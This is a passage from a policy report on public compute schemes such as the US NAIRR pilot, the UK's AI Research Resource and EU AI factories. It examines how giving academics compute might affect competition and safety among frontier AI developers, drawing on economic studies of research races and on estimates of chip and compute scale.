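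Some evidence suggests that academics work on a wider range of topics when they get cheaper access to a research tool. Aghion et al. (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, studied two ways of genetically engineering mice. The chemical company DuPont held a patent on one of them, Cre-lox, and at first used it to restrict academic research. In the late 1990s it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to relax those limits. The patent holder for the other, Knock-out, had never enforced its rights against academics, so research with Knock-out mice served as a comparison.

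After the agreement, annual public-sector research building on Cre-lox mice rose by 47% relative to that comparison. The growth came from articles with keywords that had not previously appeared in work citing the same mouse papers, which suggests researchers were moving into new topics. Private patenting didn't seem to change. The analogy with compute is loose, partly because there were only 28 original Cre-lox papers, and partly because letting one laboratory breed a mouse doesn't prevent another from breeding it too. But the result suggests that if compute became much cheaper for academics, many would use it to study questions that companies aren't studying.

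### Racing to publish first

Researchers who are free to choose their questions still face pressure to answer them before someone else does. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this race for the credit of publishing first. In the model, each researcher has a breakthrough in private and decides how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work but increases the risk that an unseen rival will publish first.

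A simplified version of the model shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a paper's value is proportional to the months t spent on it, the risk that a rival publishes first is h per month, and the loser gets nothing. The expected reward is then proportional to t·e^(−ht), which is highest at t = 1/h. Doubling the risk from 5% to 10% a month therefore cuts the best time to publish from 20 months to 10 and halves the paper's value. This version treats the rival's speed as fixed, but in the full model both researchers choose when to publish, so each has to allow for the other rushing.

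Bobtcheff and colleagues find that being closer to the technological frontier increases the benefit of letting an idea mature, which reduces the loss of quality. Researchers who are more efficient than their opponents also wait longer. If these results hold in AI, frontier compute could make some academics more patient. It could also bring more teams into the same contests, which would make everyone less patient. The theory alone doesn't show which effect would be larger.

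Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested the effect of competition in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures that includes dates and measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. This let them measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

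They estimated a project's potential by predicting how many citations the structure would receive, using facts a scientist would know at the start, such as the type of protein and how many earlier papers mentioned it. They counted a project as in a priority race if another team was working on an identical structure at the same time. Then they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. Their main sample contained 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry scientists.

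| High-potential compared with low-potential projects | Ordinary scientists | After subtracting the pattern in mission-funded consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in a priority race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% | – |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About 2.5 months (11%) shorter | Over 4 months (20%) shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

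Hill and Stein found that the effect on quality shrank by only about a tenth when they controlled for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, so the effect probably isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to work on. They also found that the same scientist did lower-quality work on her high-potential projects than on her low-potential ones, so the effect can't be due entirely to careless scientists choosing famous proteins.

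The consortia provide a better check, and they matter most for compute policy. They were publicly funded structural-genomics groups whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists' structures. If important proteins were harder for everyone, the quality of the consortia's work on them should have dropped as sharply as that of other scientists, but it dropped much less. The two groups did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, and the consortia's work was better only where competition was strong.

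The consortia also deposited structures about a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper. But they spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on others, while ordinary scientists spent less time on them. Many of the ordinary scientists also worked at universities, so neither public money nor the absence of a profit motive seems to be enough to stop a race. The consortia differed in that their funders had given them a goal other than publishing first.

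Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varying how likely it was that another team was working on the same thing. Those who thought they probably had a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they probably had none. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks (down 3.4% on a combined index, and 5–10% for substantive checks such as repeating the main experiment). These answers concern imaginary projects but agree with the archive data.

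Rushing is expensive even when the errors can be fixed. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

Scientists evidently hurry even when the penalty for coming second is modest. In the same field, Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams who lost a priority race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

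### How far this carries over to AI

Hill and Stein extended the questionnaire to other sciences, contacting nearly 100,000 researchers and receiving 8,237 complete replies. In every field, people said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly all fields they planned fewer checks. The fields included physics, ecology and social psychology, but not AI. In structural biology, a project's potential had an unusually strong effect on how much competition people expected, so important projects in other fields may suffer less.

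Hill and Stein give three conditions for the full pattern to appear elsewhere. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising, they must lose something by finishing second, and extra time must improve the work. Much capability research seems to meet all three. Researchers can see from public benchmarks which scores to beat, a second paper with the same method earns less credit, and extra time allows more repeat runs and better comparisons. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, probably fits less well because researchers agree less about which question comes next. So an academic using frontier compute to beat a benchmark would be under more pressure to rush than one using it to study an unfamiliar mechanism inside a model.

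Hill and Stein's findings in biology are good evidence that academics race each other, but only suggestive about how such a race would affect the safety of AI systems. They measured how well protein structures fitted their data, and their results don't show that an academic team would release a dangerous model sooner. But academics who publish a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can't withdraw them, so they couldn't make up later for any check they skipped to be first. How often academics would skip such checks in AI is unknown.

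### A large academic run

The Apertus language models came from one of the largest training runs that universities have led. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the models in September 2025. The largest has 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from more than 1,000 languages, using Alps, a public supercomputer with over 10,000 chips of roughly H100 class.

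By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the largest Apertus model, or about 6% of the 2023 reporting threshold. Epoch AI has estimated 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), and very tentatively 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, the first such model. By these estimates, the Swiss universities used somewhat more compute than DeepSeek used for R1, and about a sixth of the rough figure for o1, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier.

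They aimed to build a model that anyone could inspect and reuse, rather than a rival to either. It would have public weights, code and training recipe, good coverage of small languages, and training data that respected website owners' opt-out requests. On multilingual tests it did about as well as the best models of comparable openness, but it was far behind the leading commercial models. Those goals reduced its performance somewhat, and a company trying to win the AI race would have had little reason to accept that.

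This project shows that academics can manage a training run on thousands of chips without entering the race for the most capable model. It also shows how much they tend to release for anyone to use, including companies. But one project can't establish what universities in general would do, especially one that had national support and a public purpose from the start.

### Who benefits from what academics publish

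Ideas in AI can spread quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems. In 2021, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture or training methods until the day the team's own system, RoseTTAFold, came out.

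The academic model RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used 64 chips for four weeks, or 1.4 × 10^21 operations, compared with 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how, can save a follower a lot of searching. But the academics could copy AlphaFold 2 partly because it was small. Their run took about one seventy-thousandth of 10^26 operations, so without the chips, the same skill wouldn't get a university very far with a frontier language model.

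Companies copy each other in the same way. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Economists call the benefits of research to those who didn't pay for it spillovers. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. In one study it cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a rise of only 2–3% in a firm's own market value. A follower also has to work out which details matter and then do a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader continues to advance.

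Spillovers run in both directions, too, because leading companies read the academic literature and can use whatever a university publishes. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much. Some methods even favour the leader. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

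Publishing a method has a different effect if the leader already knows it and has kept it secret. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a policy newsletter essay, claims that the top companies have already tried most of the ideas that academics try, often at larger scale. The evidence is anecdotal (it includes a remark from a friend of a podcaster), but the claim is plausible because these companies have so much more compute for experiments. If the claim is right, academics with more compute would often rediscover and publish things that the leader knew and its rivals didn't.

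Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and a secret method that makes each chip three times as productive, giving it a thirtyfold advantage. If a university finds the same method and publishes it, the advantage falls to tenfold at once. Training compute for notable systems has been doubling about every six months, so a factor of three is equivalent to nine or ten months of growth. The leader would still be well ahead, but the university would have reduced its lead substantially without building a competing model.

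The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he expected openness about the science and code of advanced AI to make the race closer. The leader would then be less able to pause or to accept a safety measure that reduced performance. Bostrom was much more supportive of openness about safety methods. How much a narrower lead reduces safety spending depends on the conditions already described, including the size of the safety tax. His argument is also weaker if the findings come from far behind the frontier, because they would then contain little that is new to anyone.

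### Released models and trained people

An academic team that released a very capable model would help followers more than one that only published methods. A developer can train its own model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this can reduce the compute needed severalfold, and considers it the most convincing explanation for how followers keep up. Distillation requires little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1.

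In the strict form of distillation, a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Many companies sell access only to the text their models generate, and they can block a customer who collects too much of it. If a model's weights are public, anyone can use them to compute the probabilities, and the release can't be undone. A university that released a model near the frontier would therefore help weaker developers a good deal, and more than a company selling access to an equally good model would. The release would make little difference to the race if better open models already existed, as they did when Apertus came out.

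Academics may also take their knowledge to companies. Epoch AI observes that researchers move between companies in both directions, but that the movement towards organisations with more compute is especially clear among people leaving academia. It gives no figures for this movement, but reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, which few universities could match.

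Giving academics frontier compute could either slow or speed their move to industry. Some leave because they can't do the experiments they want, so better machines might persuade them to stay, particularly since scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. But a doctoral student who has helped train a model on thousands of chips has a skill that companies badly want and that very few people can learn elsewhere. If most of those students went to the best-paying developers, the public would in effect be training staff for the leaders. That would widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else, whereas publishing the leaders' secrets would narrow it.

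### The case for open safety research

Supporters of public compute argue that more academic research would make AI safer, whatever its effect on capabilities. According to Hyperdimensional, interpretability and alignment (getting a model to act reliably on human values) are large unsolved problems, and many good researchers can't work on them properly because universities lack the compute. It also argues that the public needs to know how these systems work and how to control them, since companies might otherwise use that knowledge in ways people would object to.

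The essay's example of an interpretability problem is that a concept such as "red" is usually spread across many of a model's units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Researchers have to untangle these patterns to learn what a model is representing. They can run the same model repeatedly, change any part of it and see what happens, but this takes a lot of compute when the model is large. A method that worked would be useful to every developer, and a university would have good reason to publish it.

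Safety research published by academics could lower the safety tax across the industry, which rivals have little incentive to do for each other. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, such research raises A, the amount of safety that a developer gets from its safety compute. Suppose two developers each have odds of three to one against causing a disaster. If a published method doubles A and neither developer changes how it uses its compute, their odds become six to one, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 56% to 73%. Work on risk compensation suggests that developers might respond by taking more risk, which would reduce the gain.

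Academics with frontier compute would also produce capability findings, which raise B, the performance that developers get from their compute. In the same model, a 20% rise in B makes everyone's systems more capable and lowers their safety odds by about 24% if θ = 1.5. Safety research would have to raise A by about 31% to offset this. If θ = 0.5, a rise of about 10% would be enough. The net effect on safety therefore depends on what academics study and on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, and sponsors can influence only the choice of topics.

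Hyperdimensional reasonably argues that more researchers with adequate machines will probably find more. But it offers no evidence that open safety research has lowered the cost of making frontier models safe, or that companies would adopt methods that slowed them down. It also treats alignment and interpretability as parts of a wider effort to keep public research level with company research, and that effort would include a lot of capability work.

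### When academic compute adds to the race

An academic project would become another racer only if it had enough compute to come close to the leaders and a reason to try to beat them. A share of one national machine wouldn't be enough, since in the earlier example even a new team with 10,000 H100-equivalents had less than a 2% chance of winning. The project would also need someone with the authority to keep its scientists on one goal for months, which Aghion and colleagues consider characteristic of a firm. Ordinary research grants don't provide the compute, the motive or the authority, but a government that set out to match the best foreign model could provide all three, as could investors who turned a university team into a company.

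Compute grants are more likely to help the developers who are already racing if academics can use the compute for whatever they like, compete to improve benchmark scores, and publish everything. Secrets that academics rediscovered would help the followers catch up, while newly trained engineers and methods that work best at large scale would mostly benefit the leaders. Academic research could therefore speed up the whole field even if the companies' ranking hardly changed.

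Sponsors could reduce this effect by reviewing capability findings before publication, but academics would resist such a rule because they earn credit by publishing first. Requiring researchers to report failed experiments might save others from repeating them, but Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Lévy (2025), in *Negative results in science*, conclude that mandatory disclosure can be a mistake when competition is severe, at least for a planner who cares most about avoiding unprofitable investments. They recommend dealing with winner-takes-all competition first and regulating transparency only once competition is mild.

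Academic compute is most likely to shift research towards safety if sponsors reserve it for that work and also pay for the people who do it. Otherwise a team that already studies safety may move its project onto the free machines and spend its own budget on something else. The protein consortia also suggest a way to limit the rush to publish. Their funders asked for broad coverage and judged them on it, and the consortia released most of their results without a paper. A similar safety programme could employ permanent staff to test methods across many models and report which methods fail. Companies would still have to adopt the results, which is more likely if a method barely reduces their models' performance or if customers and regulators ask for it.

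## How public compute schemes share out machine time

Several governments already run public compute schemes, which fund computing capacity and share it out for public purposes. Nearly all of them add new capacity rather than transfer it from commercial developers. A scheme's effect on the AI race depends on how much machine time one team can get, who may apply and for what, and what the organisers ask for in return.

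### The American pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. NAIRR connects researchers with machines, data and models that other organisations supply, and has no supercomputer of its own. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the programme, reports that 14 other federal agencies joined the pilot and 28 private partners contributed resources in kind. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

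The pilot is open to people at US universities, non-profits and federal laboratories, and to small firms that hold federal research grants. Applicants use its web portal to request a particular resource, such as time on a federal supercomputer or credits for a commercial cloud, and submit a proposal of a few pages. Reviewers consider whether the project fits the programme, needs the resource and is ready to use it. If the resource is donated, the donor may also have a part in the decision. NSF describes the partners' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". Successful research projects usually run for up to a year and receive machine time or credits, but not salaries.

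Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months and about 900 in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects. These figures don't measure how much compute each team got. Miller and Gelles estimated in 2024 that the pilot could supply 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly the theoretical peak of 3,800 H100-class chips. If 360 teams a year (900 divided by two and a half) shared that equally, each would have about ten chips. Real grants vary a lot and the pilot has probably added capacity since, but the average is clearly closer to what an ordinary university laboratory has than to what a frontier developer has.

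In September 2026 NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The operations centre's staff will coordinate the suppliers, build a single national portal, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot. NSF will review the centre after two years and may renew the award for another five years.

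The NSF award pays for coordination. NSF's terms bar the centre from using the money to do research, to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new resources. Even if the centre could spend all $7 million a year on renting chips at $2 an hour, it could run only about 400 around the clock, too few for a frontier cluster. In 2023, a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full NAIRR. The award is a little over 1% of that amount.

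NSF pays for hardware separately. It put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer at the Georgia Institute of Technology that opened to researchers nationwide in October 2026 and will contribute to NAIRR. According to Georgia Tech (2026), at least 90% of its capacity will go to national users through open peer review coordinated by ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme. Georgia Tech's example of a user is Amanda Randles, a biomedical engineer at Duke University who simulates blood flow down to individual cells. AI researchers will have to share the machine with work like hers, which has little to do with the race between AI developers.

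Machine time is also of limited use to researchers who can't pay their staff, so NAIRR can't make up for lost grants by offering more chips. NSF began terminating grants on a large scale in April 2025, and GovExec reports that some of them funded work on deepfake detection and other AI topics.

### The British machines and how to get on them

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns more of its capacity. Its two main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. The first stage cost £250 million. Isambard-AI accounted for £225 million, or about $300 million (Olson 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). That comes to about $55,000 per chip. At that price, the $20 million for Nexus would buy about 360 chips.

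UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, offers several routes to these machines. The government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes a Gateway route, which offers newcomers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months (enough to keep about five chips busy), and a Rapid Access route, which offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000. An Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 chip-hours over six months. The largest route so far, the *AI open access call*, closed in July 2026 and offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours over six or 12 months, from a total of up to 8 million.

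Academics who applied to the open access call had to be at least lecturers. They had to show that their project fitted a priority area, was either ambitious or impossible without AIRR, and needed more compute than they already had. They also had to show that they had used chips like AIRR's before and explain how they would handle ethical questions. Companies and public bodies could apply too.

Applicants then reviewed one another's proposals. Each rated up to five proposals from one to five stars and wrote comments. Anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application. UKRI put reviewers and the proposals they scored in separate pools, so nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* also forbids reviewers to use chatbots for their reviews or to share what they read. Even so, researchers racing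 to publish might hesitate to describe their best ideas to others in their field. An earlier call, the *AIRR compute opportunity* for AI in science, avoided this problem by using a panel of independent experts.

After the reviews, UKRI sorted proposals into three tiers. It funded the top tier first and could then draw lots among middle-tier proposals until the machine time ran out. Projects could start on 24 August, just over five weeks after the closing date, which is quick for a research funder. However, the award included no money for staff.

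### What the British evaluation found

The government paid the consultancy London Economics about £265,000 to evaluate AIRR. According to the contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluators were to assess whether the programme had improved access to compute and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and "safer AI". The government published their baseline evaluation in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises it.

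The evaluators thought the set-up was remarkably fast for a government project. They counted 414 projects from 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. There was enough capacity for everyone throughout the period they studied, but demand was starting to approach the limit by the end.

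The project count measures use reliably, but the survey is weaker evidence of benefit, because recipients of free machine time have good reason to praise it and some would have produced their innovations anyway on rented chips. None of the findings Salmon reports concerns safer AI or competition between developers. A companion report estimates that each £1 of public spending on compute yields £6 in economic returns, but this central estimate covers British compute investment in general.

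The lottery in the open access call could provide better evidence. If UKRI draws lots among middle-tier proposals, the winners and losers should be similar on average. An evaluator could follow both groups for a few years and compare their papers, models and jobs. This would show whether academic compute keeps people in universities or prepares them for work at frontier companies, at least for projects of ordinary size.

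Forecasts of demand need more caution. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis put current demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year. That would keep around four million H100s running continuously, roughly a quarter of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world stock. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand. Using the lower demand figure, that is about 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The two estimates can't be measuring the same thing, so the forecast of 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 is a poor guide to how many chips AIRR should buy.

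### The promise of twentyfold growth

The British government has promised to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* of 2025 sets aside up to £2 billion for public compute, including over £1 billion for this expansion. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government also promised a new facility that would double AIRR's capacity.

Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at the launch in July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking in the year to November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, as other countries built faster machines. The government added the chipmaker AMD to its list of partners in August 2026, according to the page *AI Research Resource* (2025). This suggests that new hardware is on the way.

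The twentyfold growth promised for AIRR over five years means multiplying its capacity by about 1.8 every year, no faster than public-sector computing power grew between 2019 and 2025. If companies kept up the 2.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the private sector, they would have about 140 times as much computing power after five years. AIRR's capacity relative to the private sector's would then fall to about a seventh of what it is now, even if the promise were kept in full. Companies may well slow down before then, because growing that fast takes enormous amounts of money and electricity.

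### Europe and California

The European Union's schemes are nominally larger. By October 2025, its joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 sites for AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, small companies and researchers use it. Companies can apply for small amounts of time through fast routes, while requests for over 50,000 chip-hours go through a fuller review. In September 2026 EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI, the next machine at a site in Finland (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The contract is worth less than a tenth of what xAI's Colossus hardware had cost by March 2025.

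The gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Public and private investors would pay for the sites together. The gigafactories were still only planned in late 2026, and their effect on the AI race will depend on who gets machine time.

California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage, with no chips or rules for choosing projects yet. Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, provides for a group of experts to plan a public cloud for research that benefits the public, preferably at the University of California. The plan must include a way of choosing projects. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but its work depends on funding from the state legislature.

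| Scheme | Chips | Size of grant | Eligible users | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | About 3,800 H100-class equivalents in 2024, from many suppliers | Varies by resource, usually for up to a year | US researchers and educators, some small firms | Review of fit, need and readiness |
| Nexus (US) | Perhaps a few hundred, judging by its $20 million grant | Varies by project | Researchers across the US | Open peer review for at least 90% of capacity |
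| AIRR (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel | Up to 10,000 chip-hours for newcomers, up to 1.4 million in the 2026 open call | Universities, public bodies, companies | Applicants' reviews and a partial lottery in the open call |
| AI factories (EU) | Varies across 19 sites | Up to 50,000 chip-hours on fast routes, more after fuller review | Start-ups, small companies, researchers | Depends on the route and the size of the request |
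| Gigafactories (EU) | Around 100,000 planned per site | Not yet set | Researchers and companies | Not yet set |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Not yet set | Public-interest researchers | Not yet set |

### Small grants, large grants and safety work

The British open access call had enough machine time for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. A grant of 1.4 million chip-hours is equivalent to running 160 chips for a year. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would do about 2 × 10^24 operations, or about 2% of the 2023 US reporting threshold. Training the largest Apertus model would take three such grants. Grants of this size allow serious experiments on medium-sized models but are too small for any recipient to challenge a frontier developer.

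Small grants let more teams benefit and make it unlikely that a scheme will create a new competitor. But they limit safety research, since some problems may appear only in very large models. A sponsor who wants academics to study those problems could give much larger grants to a few teams, and would have to choose the teams carefully. The UK has been moving towards larger grants. The largest in its 2026 open call was more than nine times the Innovator limit.

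The open access call also prioritised certain topics, namely AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Safety research had no priority area of its own. AI for scientific discovery includes new algorithms and software tools, so a team could use the time to make AI models more capable. A safety team could apply under the same heading, but would compete with everyone else. The government promised in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would have priority access to AIRR, and it can pause other projects for urgent national needs. NAIRR lists interpretability, security and trust as one of its four goals, alongside faster discovery, a larger workforce and more use of public and private resources.

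If half the time on Isambard-AI went to safety research, academics would get about 24 million chip-hours a year for it. That is only 2,700 chips running continuously, but a university safety group with even 100 of them could do far more than most such groups can now. An open call for AI research in general doesn't reserve any time for safety, and could easily produce more capability findings than safety findings because more researchers work on capabilities.

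### Companies on public machines

Admitting companies to a scheme affects the race more than admitting another hundred academics, because companies can sell what they build. AIRR admits companies but limits their subsidy. In the open access call, compute could cover up to 70% of a small company's eligible costs for feasibility studies and industrial research, but only 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a product. For medium-sized companies, the limits were 60% and 35%.

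Suppose a small company wins 1.4 million chip-hours for experimental development, and officials value them at $2 each. The compute is worth $2.8 million, so the project must have total eligible costs of at least $6.2 million. The company must cover the other $3.4 million itself. This keeps out companies with little money of their own and makes it harder for any company to rely on public compute alone.

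Start-ups can also apply to Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that invests in companies and gives them compute. In three months it received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million chip-hours, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, running nothing else. The figure may overstate demand, because the article's author works for io.net, a company that sells compute, and applicants tend to ask for a lot when compute is free. But it fits the evaluators' warning that demand from start-ups is beginning to strain the system, which could leave academics with less machine time.

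One AI company is using Isambard-AI to train a UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors (Covill, 2026, *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors*). Olson describes the wider British aim as a model good enough for a bank or an oil company to use if an American one becomes unavailable. This happened in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. Such a fallback may take a few customers from the leading developers, but its makers don't need to reach the frontier first, so they have little reason to skimp on testing.

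### Publication and dangerous projects

None of the four assessment criteria in the British call concerned the release of results. A university could publish everything, including a model's weights, while a company kept everything to itself. NAIRR's operations centre must emphasise openness, reciprocity and transparency when it sets security requirements. Openness also gives capability findings to every developer, so a scheme could require prompt publication of safety methods and a review before anyone releases a very capable model.

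Oversight of risky projects is thin. Ethical and responsible research is one of the British criteria that reviewers must comment on, but the reviewers are other applicants and may come from different disciplines. A materials scientist can tell whether an ethics statement is careful, but may not notice that a proposed training method could make it easier to remove a model's safeguards. UKRI and the government make the final decision and could ask a specialist to look at unusual projects. They also set usage quotas, which prevent a team from using far more time than it was given but don't show what the team is training.

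Such light controls are reasonable for 10,000 chip-hours but would be hard to defend at a gigafactory, where one team could in principle train a near-frontier model. The operator could require a safety plan for projects above a certain amount of compute, test the model before release and cut off a team's access if it broke the operator's terms.

### Who gains from donated credits

Critics argue that public compute can strengthen the companies it was meant to counterbalance. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines this risk. It divides public compute into general-purpose supercomputers, machines built mainly for AI, networks of smaller sites, and subsidies or vouchers for commercial services. It classes NAIRR and AIRR as machines built mainly for AI, although NAIRR's donated cloud credits work much like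 vouchers.

Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the big cloud companies, and that public AI machines can entrench monopolies if governments do nothing else about the market. A student who learns on one company's cloud will write software for that cloud, and may keep paying to use it once the credits run out. The company can also stop giving credits, and a researcher who depends on them may be reluctant to publish something embarrassing about the company's models.

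Donations can be large compared with the public money they accompany. In its autumn 2026 budget, the British government gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. If the companies value the credits at their normal prices, the offer probably costs them well below £200 million.

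NSF replies that the partnership has made possible research and teaching that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible, and that it lets academics benefit from fast-changing technology. The second point is a good one, because a government that buys a machine has to keep using it for years as newer ones overtake it, as Isambard-AI and Dawn's fall in the rankings shows, while a cloud company can keep offering its newest chips. A government that buys also still depends on suppliers, since most of the money for Isambard-AI's chips presumably went to Nvidia and its partners.

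Vouchers buy less machine time when market prices rise. TechRadar reports that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026, and that one large provider lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three. After such a rise, a $100,000 voucher would have bought about a third less time, while a user with an allocation of 50,000 hours on Isambard-AI would still have had all of them.

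Davies and Vipra drew on documents, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. Their findings are informed opinion about a risk, and they do not measure how much market share any supplier has gained. NAIRR's 900 or so teams are too few to matter much to a cloud company's sales, so the criticism is more convincing about habits and independence than about market power today. The criticism would become more serious if governments spent billions on vouchers. Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from public compute strategy, attaching conditions to access, providing skills and data as well as chips, and using other policies to tackle market concentration. A scheme could also reserve some publicly owned compute for people who study its donors.

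### Effects on the leading developers

The public schemes have given more researchers access to compute, and many British users say it helped them. Neither the NAIRR project counts nor the reported British findings measure whether any frontier developer changed its training plans, release dates or safety spending. Claims about competition mostly concern countries. In its call for bids, NSF refers to "unchallenged U.S. leadership", and British ministers want their country to become an AI leader. Davies and Vipra see some tension between that aim and a wider range of public-interest uses, though they add that such uses could also make a country more competitive.

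Public compute schemes are probably too small to have a large direct effect on the AI race. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and hundreds of projects share it. Even if AIRR grew twentyfold and all its chips were as good as H100s, it would have about 130,000 chips, or 7% of OpenAI's total. Any effect on the leading developers so far has probably come through published methods and trained people, which nobody has tried to measure for these schemes.

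A gigafactory could be an exception. In the earlier example with five equally productive leaders and β = 0.5, a sixth team with 100,000 H100-equivalents would win about 5.5% of the time and reduce OpenAI's chance from 24.2% to 22.9%. That calculation overstates a newcomer's chances, because it assumes equally good engineers and rivals that stay at their 2025 size. It also assumes that one team gets the whole site. If the operator divided it equally among 500 start-ups and laboratories, each would have 200 chips, only slightly more than the largest British grant provides today.

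## Outside scrutiny of company models

Academics can affect the race without competing in it, by finding faults in the models that companies sell. In the example of developers A and B, releasing without testing earns a developer 2 more than testing, whatever its rival does. Suppose outside researchers find the fault in an untested product with probability p, and the developer then loses L through departing customers, fines or higher insurance premiums. Testing becomes the better choice once p·L exceeds 2. L therefore has to exceed 4 if researchers catch half of the faulty products, and 20 if they catch one in ten, which is twice the value of the whole market when both developers test.

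To find a fault, researchers need enough access to the model and enough skill to tell a real fault from a quirk of their own test. They must also be free to publish while people still use the model, which a developer may replace within months. Customers will leave over a published fault only if they understand it and have a better product to switch to. Regulators need the legal power to act, and insurers need to estimate likely losses before they can charge careless developers more. The developer must also expect these penalties before it releases the model, or they can't affect its decision. Even then, it may shut researchers out instead of testing for longer. If only one developer lets researchers in, the public hears only about that developer's faults, and a more secretive rival may gain customers.

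### Access to models as well as chips

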